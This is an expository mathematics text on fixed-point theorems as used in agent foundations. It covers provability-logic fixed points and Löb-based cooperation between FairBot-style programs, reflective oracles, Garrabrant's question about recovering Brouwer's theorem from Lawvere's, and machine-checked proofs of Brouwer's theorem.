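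The table always settles. A formula that begins with a box is true at world 0 and stays false once it becomes false, so it changes at most once. The values of the boxes at one world determine p at that world, and the values of the boxes and p together determine the boxes at the next world. If no box changes from one world to the next, nothing changes after that. An equation with n boxes and no letter besides p has therefore settled by world n. For example, in p ↔ ¬□□p, the letter p is false at worlds 0 and 1 and true from world 2 on, so the solution is ¬□□⊥.

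A formula can express any such list of truth values. If □ⁿ stands for n boxes in a row, the formula □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ ∧ ¬□ⁿ⊥ is true only at world n. If p is true at finitely many worlds, the solution is the formulas for those worlds joined with "or". If p is false at finitely many worlds, the solution is the negation of the formula built in the same way from the worlds where p is false.

The table also shows whether the solution is true as a sentence of arithmetic. Peano arithmetic proves only true sentences, so □ⁿ⊥ is false for every n, just as it is at all sufficiently high worlds. The truth value of p in arithmetic is therefore the value it settles at in the table. If p is true at every world, Peano arithmetic also proves it. The sentence ¬□⊥ is false at world 0 and true at every higher world, so it is true but unprovable.

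When the equation contains letters other than p, substitution is quicker than a table. If p occurs inside only one box, we first replace that box with ⊤ on the right-hand side, then put the resulting formula in place of p inside the original box. In p ↔ □(p → q), the first step gives ⊤ and the second gives □(⊤ → q), which simplifies to □q. To check this solution, we prove □q ↔ □(□q → q). The harder direction, from right to left, is Löb's axiom. In the proof of Löb's theorem, the self-referential sentence B was equivalent to □B → A. The first step gives A and the second gives □A → A, so B was equivalent to the formula that the theorem is about.

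To see why substitution works on a chain, write the equation as p ↔ B(□D(p)), where B is now the part of the formula outside the box, and let u be the lowest world at which D(p) is false. The box is true at u and below, so p has the same value as B(⊤) at those worlds. Hence D(B(⊤)), like D(p), is true below u and false at u. Both □D(p) and □D(B(⊤)) are therefore true up to u and false above it, so □D(B(⊤)) can replace □D(p) in the equation. If D(p) is never false, both boxes are true everywhere. When p occurs in several boxes, Arbital's procedure removes them one at a time.

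### Why there is only one solution

Suppose that p and p′ both solve an equation that is modalized in p. At world 0 every boxed formula is true, so the equation gives p and p′ the same value there. If p and p′ agree at every world below n, each boxed formula has the same value at n for both solutions, because its value depends only on lower worlds. The equation then gives p and p′ the same value at n. By induction, they agree at every world. The same argument works on trees, so by Segerberg's theorem GL proves that the two solutions are equivalent.

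Löb's axiom excludes two arrangements of worlds in which the argument would fail. In the first, a world sees itself. If it sees no other world, □p has the same value as p there, so p ↔ □p holds whether p is true or false, and p ↔ ¬□p holds in neither case. In the second, the worlds descend forever without a lowest one. Then p ↔ □p has one solution that is true at every world and another that is false at every world.

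The existence of solutions in turn implies Löb's axiom. *Constructive Modalities with Provability Smack* considers a weaker constructive logic that has □A → □□A but not Löb's axiom. It proves that an algebraic model of this logic satisfies the axiom exactly when every modalized equation in one letter has a solution in the model. *Lewisian Fixed Points I* (2019) points out that the step from solutions to the axiom is Löb's own argument, which needs only a solution of B ↔ (□B → A).

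The uniqueness of fixed points can be used to prove that they exist. GL has the Beth property, which means that if a condition determines a letter completely, some formula without that letter defines it. A modalized equation determines p completely, so there is a formula for p, although this argument doesn't show how to find it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Franco Montagna showed in 1984 that the fixed-point theorem fails for the straightforward extension of GL with "for all" and "there exists".

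### Two equations outside the theorem

In p ↔ ¬p and p ↔ p, the letter p occurs outside any box, so its value at a world depends on its value at the same world. The first equation has no solution, because no truth value equals its opposite. Every formula solves the second. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the first equation corresponds to the earlier map x ↦ 1 − x on two values, and the second to the map x ↦ x, which fixes both.

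The diagonal lemma applies only to properties of code numbers that arithmetic can express, such as "is not provable". It doesn't produce a sentence that solves p ↔ ¬p, because that would require the property "is not true", which, by Tarski's theorem, arithmetic cannot express.

A solution can exist even when the condition on boxes fails. For example, p ↔ (p ∨ ¬p) has the single solution ⊤. According to Arbital, finding a necessary condition for fixed points to exist is an open problem.

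The calculation with worlds suggests that liar paradoxes don't arise here because the value of a box never depends on the value of p at the same world. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on provability logic attributes their absence to formal provability being much more precisely defined than truth or knowledge. But precision alone can't be the reason, because the rule "output the opposite of your own output" is precise and no program can follow it.

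### Programs that cooperate by proof

Many of MIRI's papers cite Löb's theorem. Patrick LaVictoire, quoted in MIRI's *New report* (2015), writes that the theorem illustrates the kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) apply the theorem to programs that play the prisoner's dilemma once and can read each other's source code.

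A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is safe, but it defects against an equivalent program with slightly different code. Barasz and colleagues study FairBot, which cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Since Peano arithmetic proves only true sentences, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

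Suppose that two versions of FairBot play each other. Let p mean that the first cooperates and q that the second does. By the programs' definitions, p ↔ □q and q ↔ □p, the pair of equations solved above. It may seem equally consistent for both programs to find no proof and defect, but the only solution is that both cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this, using Löb's theorem:

1. If p ∧ q is provable, then p and q are each provable, so both programs cooperate.
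2. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □(p ∧ q) → (p ∧ q).
3. By Löb's theorem, it proves p ∧ q.

The proof uses only the two equations, so the programs can be written in different languages. A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs, but it can check every proof up to some length N. Barasz and colleagues note that two such programs still cooperate if N is large enough, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for proofs of limited length.

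The outcome depends on which action requires a proof. If each program defects when it can prove that the other defects, and otherwise cooperates, the same pair of equations holds with p and q standing for defection, so both programs defect.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn more. PrudentBot avoids this by cooperating only if two conditions hold: Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and Peano arithmetic with the extra axiom ¬□⊥ proves that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot needs the extra axiom to cooperate with FairBot. FairBot cooperates with a program that always defects exactly if □⊥ is true, so it defects, but proving this requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent. When the opponent always cooperates, PrudentBot's second condition becomes □(¬□⊥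 → ⊥), which is equivalent to □□⊥. This is false, so PrudentBot defects.

The same method settles Matching Pennies without a contradiction. Suppose the first player, who wants to match, plays heads if it can prove that the second plays heads, and otherwise tails. The second player plays tails if it can prove that the first plays heads, and otherwise heads. With p and q for "the first plays heads" and "the second plays heads", the equations are p ↔ □q and q ↔ ¬□p:

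| World | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | false |
| 1 | false | false |
| 2 | false | true |
| 3 | false | true |

The values settle on tails for the first player and heads for the second, so the second player wins. The first player would win by playing heads, but Peano arithmetic can't prove that the second plays heads, because q is equivalent to the unprovable sentence ¬□□⊥. Provability logic determines both programs' actions, but these actions are not an equilibrium. Players that use a reflective oracle each choose heads half the time and win half the time.

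Barasz and colleagues stress how artificial their setting is, because the programs exchange source code with perfect reliability and their computations may be intractable. They also leave open what such programs should do in games with several good outcomes, such as coordination games.

### Two machines that repeat the oracle's answers

A reflective oracle can replace the search for proofs. Machine M queries the oracle on whether machine N outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs the answer, and N does the same with M. Let x and y be the probabilities that M and N output 1. By the two reflection conditions of Fallenstein and colleagues, x must be 1 if y is above 1/2 and 0 if y is below 1/2, and the same holds with x and y exchanged.

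If y is above 1/2, then x is 1 and so y is 1. If y is below 1/2, both are 0. If y is exactly 1/2, then x must also be 1/2, since any other value would force y to be 0 or 1. So there are three solutions, as there are for a single machine that repeats the oracle's answer about itself. The queries concern only these two machines, so each solution extends to a full reflective oracle. If output 1 stands for cooperation, one oracle makes both machines cooperate, another makes both defect, and a third makes each cooperate independently with probability 1/2, so that both cooperate a quarter of the time.

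The modal equations can be solved in order, even though they look like the oracle's pair. At world 0 the boxed formulas are true whatever p and q are, and each later world depends only on worlds already solved. The oracle's two answers depend on each other at the same time, so neither can be determined first.

Something similar happens if programs respond directly to each other's actions. If each cooperates exactly when the other does, the equations are p ↔ q and q ↔ p, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection solve them. In earlier work, Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge looked for fixed points of such strategies. Barasz and colleagues object that in many interesting cases there are several fixed points or none, so the approach doesn't give an algorithm for choosing an action.

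### A different use of topology

Topology also appears in provability logic, but as a way to interpret formulas rather than to prove that fixed points exist. One can evaluate formulas at the points of a topological space instead of at worlds, counting □A as true at a point x if A is true at all other points sufficiently close to x. Leo Esakia showed in 1981 that GL's axioms hold in a space exactly when it is scattered, meaning that every nonempty subset has a point that is not a limit of the subset's other points.

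The set containing 0 and the fractions 1, 1/2, 1/3, … is scattered. Each fraction is an isolated point, so it behaves like world 0, and the point 0 behaves like world 1. The interval [0, 1] is not scattered, because each of its points is a limit of others. On this interval, p ↔ □p has many solutions, including p true everywhere and p false everywhere. A convex set with more than one point contains a segment, so it is not scattered either. Löb's axiom therefore fails in all the convex sets to which Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems apply, except single points.

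### The three kinds of fixed point compared

| | Modal | Brouwer | Kakutani |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is fixed | A formula, up to provable equivalence | A point x with f(x) = x | A point x that belongs to F(x) |
| Hypotheses | p occurs only inside boxes | Continuous map from a nonempty compact convex set in finite dimensions to itself | Nonempty compact convex set; nonempty convex values; closed graph |
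| Existence | Always | Always | Always |
| Uniqueness | Always | Not in general | Not in general |
| Explicit form | A formula without p | None in general | None in general |
| Computability | An algorithm finds the solution | For computable maps, approximate fixed points are computable, but exact ones may not be from dimension two upwards | No general method; some reflective oracles are limit computable, but none is computable |
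| Plain liar | p ↔ ¬p is excluded and has no solution; p ↔ ¬□p gives consistency | x = 1 − x has the solution 1/2; the version with a jump is excluded | Filling in the jump gives the fixed point 1/2 |

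## Whether diagonal arguments and Brouwer's theorem share a source

Self-referential sentences come from the diagonal lemma, while the existence proofs for logical inductors and reflective oracles use topology. Garrabrant (2018), in *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, divides fixed-point theorems the same way, grouping the diagonal lemma with the theorems of Cantor, Gödel and Löb, and the intermediate value theorem with those of Brouwer and Kakutani. A theorem that F. William Lawvere published in 1969 covers the first group, and Garrabrant asks whether it could also yield Brouwer's theorem.

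### Lawvere's theorem

Let A and B be sets, and let each element a of A name a function from A to B, whose value at x is h(a, x). In its simplest form, Lawvere's theorem is that if every function from A to B has a name, then every function g from B to itself has a fixed point.

To prove this, consider the function that sends x to g(h(x, x)). It has a name a, so h(a, x) = g(h(x, x)) for every x. Putting a in place of x gives

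h(a, a) = g(h(a, a)),

so h(a, a) is a fixed point of g.

If B is {0, 1}, the map that swaps 0 and 1 has no fixed point, so the elements of A can't name all functions from A to {0, 1}. Each such function corresponds to a subset of A, the set of elements it sends to 1, so no set has enough elements to name all its subsets, which is Cantor's theorem. For arbitrary functions between sets, Lawvere's theorem is useful only in this negative form, because any set B with at least two elements has a map to itself without a fixed point.

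The proof still works when restricted to a class of functions, such as the computable or the continuous ones, provided the class contains h and g. For the halting argument, let h(a, x) be 1 if machine a halts on x and 0 otherwise. Every computable function d with values 0 and 1 has a name, because a machine can compute d(x), then halt if the result is 1 and loop if it is 0. If h were computable, the proof would give the swap a fixed point, but it has none, so h is not computable. nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem* gives the general version, which replaces sets and functions with the objects and maps of a suitable category. It lists Cantor's argument, Gödel's argument and the halting argument as instances.

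If machines may also fail to give an output, the same proof produces a fixed point instead of a contradiction. A universal machine can run any program on any input, so h is computable in this wider sense. A program that tries to compute its own output and then swap it runs forever, and "no output" is a fixed point of the swap.

### The converse problem

Brouwer's theorem implies that every continuous map from [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point, which is the conclusion of Lawvere's theorem for continuous maps. Garrabrant asks whether [0, 1] also satisfies Lawvere's hypothesis, which requires a topological space X and a continuous function h from X × X to [0, 1] such that every continuous function from X to [0, 1] equals h(x, ·) for some point x in X. If such an X and h existed, Lawvere's proof would give Brouwer's theorem for the interval. A similar space for the n-dimensional ball would give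 the theorem in n dimensions.

The question arose from agents that observe one another. Suppose each agent in a space X sees one other agent and then chooses between two actions, and let h(a, x) be the probability that agent a takes the first action when it sees agent x. Garrabrant wants h to be continuous, so that a small change in an agent changes its behaviour only slightly. He also wants X to contain, for every continuous policy, an agent that carries it out. One such policy is to take the first action with probability 1 − h(x, x), which is the probability that x would take the second action if it saw a copy of itself. When an agent with this policy sees a copy of itself, its probability p of taking the first action satisfies p = 1 − p, so p is 1/2.

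Diagonalization doesn't rule out a space X that can name all continuous functions from X to the interval, because the argument needs a continuous map without a fixed point, and every continuous map from the interval to itself has one. A quarter turn of the circle has no fixed point, so no space X can name all continuous functions from X to the circle. Garrabrant uses this as a test, since a construction that would work equally well for the circle must contain a mistake.

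He originally asked for a space in which every policy has exactly one name, and the name varies continuously with the policy. Sam Eisenstat showed that this is impossible, because Lawvere's proof would then give each map g a fixed point that varies continuously with g. No such choice of fixed points exists, because the fixed point of the earlier map, which moves the middle third of the interval by a tiny amount s, jumps across the middle third when s changes sign. *Homotopies and the universal fixed point property* (Szymik, 2012) finds severe restrictions on such continuous choices in many other spaces. This obstruction disappears if a policy may have several names, because different names can lead to different fixed points.

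Compact metric spaces can't solve the problem either. On such a space, a single limit on how sharply h(a, x) can change with x applies to every name a, because h is continuous. If the space is infinite, it therefore contains two points so close together that h(a, x) differs by less than 1/2 between them for every a. Some continuous function is 0 at one of these points and 1 at the other, so it has no name. If the space is finite, it has too few names for all its functions. In the comments on Garrabrant's post, Alex Mennen writes up a proof by David Simmons that extends this idea to all locally compact Polish spaces, which include the line, the plane and all other finite-dimensional Euclidean spaces. Mennen points out that Polish spaces are a natural setting for computability, so the result makes a computable solution less likely.

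### McCallum's claimed answer

In the preprint *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, McCallum (2020) claims that no topological space X solves Garrabrant's problem. He requires the set of continuous functions from X to [0, 1] to have a suitable topology, which does not exist for every X.

McCallum's proof uses the fact that Lawvere's argument is constructive, while Brouwer's theorem has no constructive proof. Given h, a map g and a name for the diagonal function, Lawvere's argument produces a fixed point of g by substitution. McCallum therefore tries to build a restricted model of mathematics that contains the supposed h and a continuous map of the interval with no fixed point in the model. For this he relies on the equivalence of Brouwer's theorem and weak Kőnig's lemma over a weak system of axioms, a result in Stephen Simpson's work on which axioms are needed to prove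 theorems.

This step looks doubtful. The equivalence holds only in two or more dimensions, as do Orevkov's and Baigger's constructions of computable maps without computable fixed points. On the interval, the earlier proof that every computable map has a computable fixed point works in the weak system, so the map that McCallum needs doesn't seem to exist. Using maps of the square would at best show that no space names all continuous functions to the square, which would not rule out one that does so for the interval.

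In his forum post *Scott Garrabrant’s problem on recovering Brouwer as a corollary of Lawvere*, McCallum writes only that he claims to resolve the question. Mennen found a problem with his earlier positive answer, which used uncountably long strings of 0s and 1s as points. The preprint keeps these strings but modifies the problem by putting two topologies on the same set, a finer one for points used as names and a coarser one for points used as inputs. More functions are continuous under the finer topology, so the diagonal function may be continuous under it but not under the coarser one, and then it might not have a name. McCallum adds a condition to exclude this case. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) describes the result as a proposed connection, notes that the extra condition doesn't follow from the existence of names, and does not reproduce the proofs. Garrabrant's original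 question is best regarded as open.

### Naming functions with a reflective oracle

Reflective oracles solve a weaker version of the problem, in which computability replaces continuity. Given a reflective oracle, let X be the set of whole numbers, used as codes for machines that consult this oracle. A function f from X to [0, 1] is computable if some such machine, for every input n in X, outputs 1 with probability f(n) and 0 with probability 1 − f(n). The machine's code is a name for f.

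A machine that may run forever doesn't define such a function by itself, but the oracle's completed probabilities supply the missing values. Let h(a, n) be the completed probability that machine a outputs 1 on input n. The earlier machine that combines a binary search with coin flips always halts and outputs 1 with exactly this probability, so h is computable too. If machine a already halts with output 0 or 1, completion doesn't change its output probabilities, so every computable function has a name, as Lawvere's theorem requires.

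For example, a machine could take an input n, draw two independent samples that are each 1 with probability h(n, n), and output 0 if both are 1 and 1 otherwise. It outputs 1 with probability 1 − h(n, n)². When the machine is given its own code, its probability p of outputting 1 must satisfy p = 1 − p², so p is about 0.618.

The same method gives Brouwer's theorem in every dimension. Given a continuous map of a cube, one can supply all machines with a table of information about the map and take a reflective oracle for these machines. The map is computable for machines with the table and the oracle, so Lawvere's argument gives it a fixed point. This is circular as a proof of Brouwer's theorem, because the existence of reflective oracles depends on Kakutani's theorem, which generalizes Brouwer's.

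It also doesn't answer Garrabrant's topological question. The whole numbers are isolated points, so every function on them is continuous. There are uncountably many such functions but only countably many codes, so some functions have no code.

Garrabrant also posed a stronger problem, in which a policy may refer to the name of the agent that carries it out. One example is an agent F that treats every opponent as the opponent treats F, so that h(F, x) = h(x, F). With a reflective oracle, Kleene's recursion theorem provides such an agent, as well as an agent U that does the reverse, with h(U, x) = 1 − h(x, U). When F and U meet, each takes the first action with probability 1/2. When F meets itself, the equation reduces to p = p, so the choice of oracle determines p.

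### Miller's sequence of real numbers

About a decade before reflective oracles were introduced, Miller, in *Degrees of Unsolvability of Continuous Functions*, used a fixed point to build a list of real numbers that resists diagonalization. He used the list to show that some continuous functions on [0, 1] have no simplest description, meaning one that a machine can compute from any other description of the same function.

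Suppose a machine receives the binary digits of every number in a sequence μ. Some numbers have two binary expansions, such as 1/2, which is both 0.1000… and 0.0111…. A machine computes a real number uniformly from μ if it approximates the same number to any precision, whichever expansions it receives. In Miller's sequence, whenever machine n computes a number between 0 and 1 uniformly from μ, that number is the nth entry, μ(n).

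Cantor's method still finds a number missing from the list, but not uniformly, because the number it finds can depend on which expansions represent the entries. The method starts with the interval [0, 1] and moves to the left or right third, whichever avoids the first entry. It then divides that third in the same way to avoid the second entry, and so on. If the first entry is 1/2, both thirds avoid it, and Miller's version of the method may choose the left third when it reads the binary expansion 0.1000… and the right third when it reads 0.0111….

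Miller also proves that such a list must contain uncomputable numbers. His proof adapts Orevkov's map from the computable points of a square to its edge.

### The two fixed-point proofs compared

Miller's existence proof applies the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem to the infinite cube. Given a sequence a, the permitted values for the nth entry of the new sequence form the smallest closed interval containing the results of running machine n on every binary description of a. A run that computes a number contributes that number, and a run that stops giving approximations contributes the whole interval still possible. These intervals are nonempty and convex, and the graph of the resulting set-valued map is closed because the binary descriptions of a sequence form a compact set. A fixed point of this map is a sequence of the required kind.

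Suppose machine n reads the first binary digit of the nth entry and computes 1 minus that digit. The result is 1 if the entry is below 1/2 and 0 if it is above. The number 1/2 has two binary expansions, one starting with 0 and the other with 1, so both results occur there and every value from 0 to 1 is permitted. This is again the filled-in step function, and μ(n) must be 1/2. The liar machine leads to the same map, but its freedom at 1/2 comes from the oracle's random answer. In both constructions, a machine that never produces any output can have any value.

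The (query, eval) map for reflective oracles follows each machine for one step, whereas Miller's map uses complete runs. Nevertheless, each kind of object yields the other:

- **From an oracle to a sequence.** Take the completed probabilities of all machines as the sequence. Binary search gives a machine with the oracle a valid binary expansion of every entry. If some program computes a number x uniformly from these expansions, the machine can run this program and use coin flips to output 1 with probability x. Its own completed probability is then x, so x is in the sequence.
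- **From a sequence to an oracle.** Reserve entries of μ for all the values of query and eval. The program for an eval entry calculates it from other entries by the one-step rules. The program for query(M, p) waits until eval(M) is clearly above or below p, then gives 1 or 0. At a tie it waits forever, so any value is allowed, just as the reflection conditions require. The recursion theorem lets these programs refer to one another's entries.

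Both arguments follow directly from the definitions. They are not part of Miller's paper, and his existence proof uses neither.

### A universe in which the reals are countable

In *The Countable Reals* (2024), Bauer and Hanson use Miller's sequence μ to build a topos, a mathematical universe with its own sets, functions and logic. A statement is true there if a single machine can produce evidence for it from any binary description of μ. The real numbers between 0 and 1 in this universe correspond to those that a machine can compute from μ, with the same result whichever description it receives. All of these numbers appear in μ, so within the universe the whole numbers suffice to list the reals.

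This doesn't contradict Cantor's theorem, because the universe's logic lacks the law of excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or false, and the axiom of countable choice. Without them, we can't always choose between two intervals that would both work in Cantor's method. The infinite sequences of 0s and 1s are still uncountable there, because swapping 0 and 1 has no fixed point.

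The infinite cube is also countable in this universe, so the whole numbers can index all sequences of numbers between 0 and 1. Each sequence is a function from the whole numbers to [0, 1], so the hypothesis of Lawvere's theorem holds. Every map from the interval to itself therefore has a fixed point, and the same argument covers cubes of any finite dimension and the infinite cube. Bauer and Hanson show that no function from the reals to the reals has a jump in this universe, but they leave open whether all such functions are continuous. Brouwer's theorem fails in another universe based on computation, the one that uses ordinary machines, where Orevkov's work gives a continuous map from the square to itself that moves every point.

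Bauer and Hanson thus derive Brouwer's theorem from Lawvere's, as Garrabrant hoped to do, but only for the functions in their universe. They also need the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem to obtain Miller's sequence, so their derivation, like the one from reflective oracles, is not an independent proof of the ordinary Brouwer theorem.

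## The analysis a reader trained in logic needs

Readers who come to these constructions from logic often know the diagonal lemma and Löb's theorem well but have little practice with limits. This claim is based on a handful of impressions, not a survey of logic courses. Garrabrant's *Fixed Point Exercises* (2018) allows a rough comparison. It introduces three sets of exercises, developed with Sam Eisenstat's help, on topological fixed points, diagonalization and iteration. The diagonalization set covers what a logic course might: Cantor's theorem, the halting problem, programs that print their own code, the diagonal lemma, and the theorems of Gödel, Löb and Tarski. Only one of its thirteen exercises mentions continuous functions, and none requires a limit. The topological set needs a convergent subsequence from the second exercise on.

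Specialists also make mistakes in the analysis. A reader of the 2013 draft by Christiano and colleagues on probabilities of sentences pointed out that it cited Kakutani's original theorem, which covers only finite-dimensional spaces, for an infinite-dimensional one. The draft also used only sequences to check that a graph was closed, which is not enough in every topological space. The reader didn't think either gap was a real problem. The Fan-Glicksberg theorem covers the infinite-dimensional case, and sequences are enough here because the language has only countably many sentences, which makes the space metrizable. One draft is little evidence about logicians in general, but a newcomer should take most care with these steps.

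### What carries over from logic

A logician already knows one compact space, the set of truth assignments to the letters p₁, p₂, p₃, …. Each assignment is an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, so it is a point of the infinite cube. By the compactness theorem of propositional logic, a set of formulas has a satisfying assignment if each of its finite subsets has one. The theorem is equivalent to the compactness of the set of assignments in the product topology.

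The proof of the compactness theorem for propositional logic also resembles the earlier proof that the infinite cube is compact, which thins out a sequence one coordinate at a time. For each n, we take an assignment that satisfies the first n formulas. Infinitely many of these assignments agree on p₁, so we keep those and discard the rest. Infinitely many of the remaining ones agree on p₂, and so on. The values chosen this way satisfy every formula, because each formula contains only finitely many letters.

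In their existence proof, Christiano and colleagues use logical compactness to show that f(P) is never empty and topological compactness to obtain a fixed point. Convexity is less familiar from logic, and the set of all sequences of 0s and 1s is not convex.

### The facts behind each step

Neither existence proof uses derivatives or integrals. Both rely on the fact that sums, products and maxima of continuous functions are continuous, which follows from short estimates. If a and b each change by at most 0.01, then a + b changes by at most 0.02 and max(a, b) by at most 0.01. If a and b also stay between 0 and 1, their product changes by at most 0.02. In the rule for an oracle call,

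(1 − q) × eval(N) + q × eval(N′),

changing all three numbers by at most 0.01 changes the result by at most 0.02.

The table pairs the steps of the two proofs with the facts they need. *Lecture 12* (2026), from a course at Trinity College Dublin, is another source for the statement of Brouwer's theorem and some simple examples.

| Step | Fact it needs | Where to learn it |
|---|---|---|
| **Logical inductor:** orders vary continuously with prices | Sums, products, maxima and safe reciprocals of continuous functions are continuous | A first analysis course, under continuity |
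| The price-adjustment map has a fixed point | The cube is compact and convex; Brouwer's theorem | Topological exercises 1 to 10; *Lecture 12* |
| MarketMaker's search ends | A continuous function that is at most 0 at a point stays below 2⁻ⁿ near it; every region of the cube contains rational points | A first analysis course |
| **Reflective oracle:** the pairs of tables form a compact set | Convergent subsequences, one coordinate at a time; the product topology | A first topology course, under countable products |
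| The permitted new pairs form a convex set | Weighted averages of permitted values are permitted | Topological exercise 12 |
| The graph is closed | Equations between continuous expressions survive limits; a strict inequality at a point also holds near it | Topological exercises 11 to 13 |
| The set-valued map has a fixed point | Kakutani's theorem in infinitely many dimensions | Topological exercise 13, then Delatte's lecture |
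| The table eval matches what machines do | Induction on the number of steps | Any logic course |

A reader can skip homology, a part of topology, because Brouwer's theorem can be proved by colouring triangles instead. Many accounts of the theorem start with homology because the classical proof by contradiction uses it. One is *Brouwer fixed-point theorem*, a page on the website of the proof assistant Lean (software that checks formal proofs).

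The reader also doesn't need general locally convex spaces, nets, or Tychonoff's theorem for uncountable products, because the oracle proof has only countably many coordinates.

### Garrabrant and Eisenstat's exercises

The first three exercises in the topological set are one-dimensional. Exercise 1 is the one-dimensional case of Sperner's lemma: a path of blue and green points that starts blue and ends green has an odd number of edges joining different colours. Exercise 2 uses this to prove the intermediate value theorem, taking as given that every bounded sequence has a convergent subsequence. Exercise 3 deduces Brouwer's theorem for the interval.

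The next four exercises repeat this in the plane. Sperner's lemma for triangles leads to a statement about maps from a triangle to a coloured disc, then to Brouwer's theorem for a triangle, and then to the theorem for any compact convex set. Exercises 9 and 10 extend the lemma and the theorem to all dimensions. Several readers got stuck on the geometry here. Cutting a tetrahedron at the midpoints of its edges gives four smaller tetrahedra and an octahedron, and the octahedron has to be cut again.

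Exercise 8 asks for a family of maps that varies continuously with a number t, but whose fixed points can't be chosen continuously. One reader's answer was

fₜ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(10(t − x))).

The only fixed point is close to 1 when t is below about 0.319 and close to 0 when t is above about 0.681. Between those values there are three fixed points, and any choice of one fixed point for each t must jump somewhere as t rises from 0 to 1.

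The last three exercises prove Kakutani's theorem, treating its two conditions, a closed graph and convex values, separately. Exercise 11 concerns a set-valued map F whose graph is a limit of graphs of continuous functions, meaning that each point of either graph gets close to the other graph. By Brouwer's theorem, each continuous function has a fixed point xₙ, so (xₙ, xₙ) is on its graph and close to the graph of F. A subsequence of the xₙ converges to some x. If the graph of F is closed, it contains (x, x), so x is a fixed point of F. Exercise 12 uses the convexity of the values to show that every map that meets Kakutani's conditions is such a limit, and exercise 13 combines the two results.

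A reader noticed that exercise 11 needs the graph to be closed, which the exercise doesn't state. For example, if we remove the value 1/2 from the filled-in step function's values at x = 1/2, steeper and steeper ramps still approach the graph, but the function no longer has a fixed point.

The ten iteration exercises form two independent chains. One goes from Banach's theorem to gradient descent and Markov chains, and the other from order-preserving maps to the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which guarantees that such maps have fixed points without requiring continuity. The full sequence of posts, *Fixed Points*, also includes a discussion and four examples of research, three of them on the converse of Lawvere's theorem.

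Garrabrant gives two answers when people ask what mathematics to study for agent foundations. One is that he has found the introductory class in every subfield helpful, and later classes much less so. The other is to learn enough mathematics to understand all fixed-point theorems. He considers the answers very similar, because these theorems come from all over mathematics. In his discussion of the exercises, he places Lawvere's theorem in algebra, Banach's in analysis, Brouwer's in topology, Gödel's in logic and Sperner's lemma in combinatorics.

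For someone who only wants to follow the two existence proofs, the first answer is more accurate. Introductory analysis and a little topology cover everything in the table except the fixed-point theorems, which the exercises prove in finite dimensions. The second answer also requires Banach's theorem and the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which neither proof uses. One reader of the exercises, who had begun the year with basic algebra and statistics, reported being able to work through logical induction later that year.

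### Three mistakes that logical training invites

The reflection conditions generally allow many oracles, unlike a modalized equation in GL, which has one solution that a formula expresses. One can still define a particular oracle, for example by listing all the table entries and giving each in turn the lowest value compatible with the earlier choices. Compactness guarantees that some oracle has all the chosen values, but which oracle results depends on the order of the list. Such choices can also jump, as in the family fₜ, where the lowest fixed point drops from about 0.999 to about 0.11 as t passes 0.319.

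**Treating an existence proof as an algorithm.** The proof of the diagonal lemma shows exactly how to write down the sentence, whereas the proof of Brouwer's theorem ends with a convergent subsequence that no general procedure can find. *Formalization of Brouwer's Fixed point Theorem* (Lyu, 2025) calls its machine-checked proof "constructive", although it ends with this same step. Only the finite search before that step is constructive.

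A set-valued map can have a closed graph without being continuous, although the two conditions are equivalent for single-valued functions into a compact set. A closed graph requires every limit of allowed input-value pairs to be allowed, but an allowed pair need not be a limit of pairs with other inputs. For example, the filled-in step function allows the value 1/2 at x = 1/2, but only 0 or 1 at nearby inputs. Lean's page *Kakutani fixed-point theorem* calls the closed-graph condition "upper hemicontinuity", which makes it easier to confuse with continuity.

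### Machine-checked proofs

Brouwer's theorem is number 36 on a well-known list of theorems to prove in computer-checkable form. According to Freek Wiedijk's *Formalizing 100 Theorems* (2026), proof assistants had checked proofs of 99% of the theorems on the list by April 2026. Lean's page on Brouwer's theorem mentions proofs in HOL Light, Isabelle, Coq and Lean. The Isabelle proof is Robert Himmelmann's translation of John Harrison's HOL Light proof, and it follows an argument by Kuhn instead of the usual one from Sperner's lemma.

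Brouwer's theorem was slower to reach Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. When Bailey (2024) asked on a Lean forum whether Mathlib had it, the reply pointed to a separate proof in Lean 3, an older version of the language. According to Lean's page *Schauder fixed-point theorem*, by June 2026 Mathlib contained part of the work on Sperner's lemma, and a proposal to add Brouwer's theorem was pending.

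Lyu and Li (2026), in *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean*, describe a separate Lean proof of 4,768 lines. It suits a reader trained in logic because it keeps the counting separate from the analysis. The proof uses all points whose coordinates are multiples of 1/l, for a whole number l, rather than a cut-up triangle, and ranks the points once by each coordinate. Each point's colour is a coordinate that the map f does not lower. A theorem by Herbert Scarf, proved with another count of rooms and doors, then gives a set C of coordinates and a small group of points whose colours are exactly the coordinates in C.

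With three coordinates and l = 1000, the points in the group differ by less than 0.008 in each coordinate, and any coordinate outside C is below 0.004. So far the proof has used only finite sets and estimates.

The analysis begins when we let l grow. There are finitely many possible sets C, so one of them occurs infinitely often. By compactness, the corresponding groups have a subsequence that shrinks to a point z. The coordinates of z outside C are 0, and f doesn't lower any of the coordinates in C. Comparing sums of coordinates, as in the proof by colouring triangles, then gives f(z) = z.

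Lyu and Li extend the theorem to products of simplices, because a list of mixed strategies in a game is a point of such a product. The extension also covers the cube of prices in logical induction, since each interval from 0 to 1 is a simplex with two corners.

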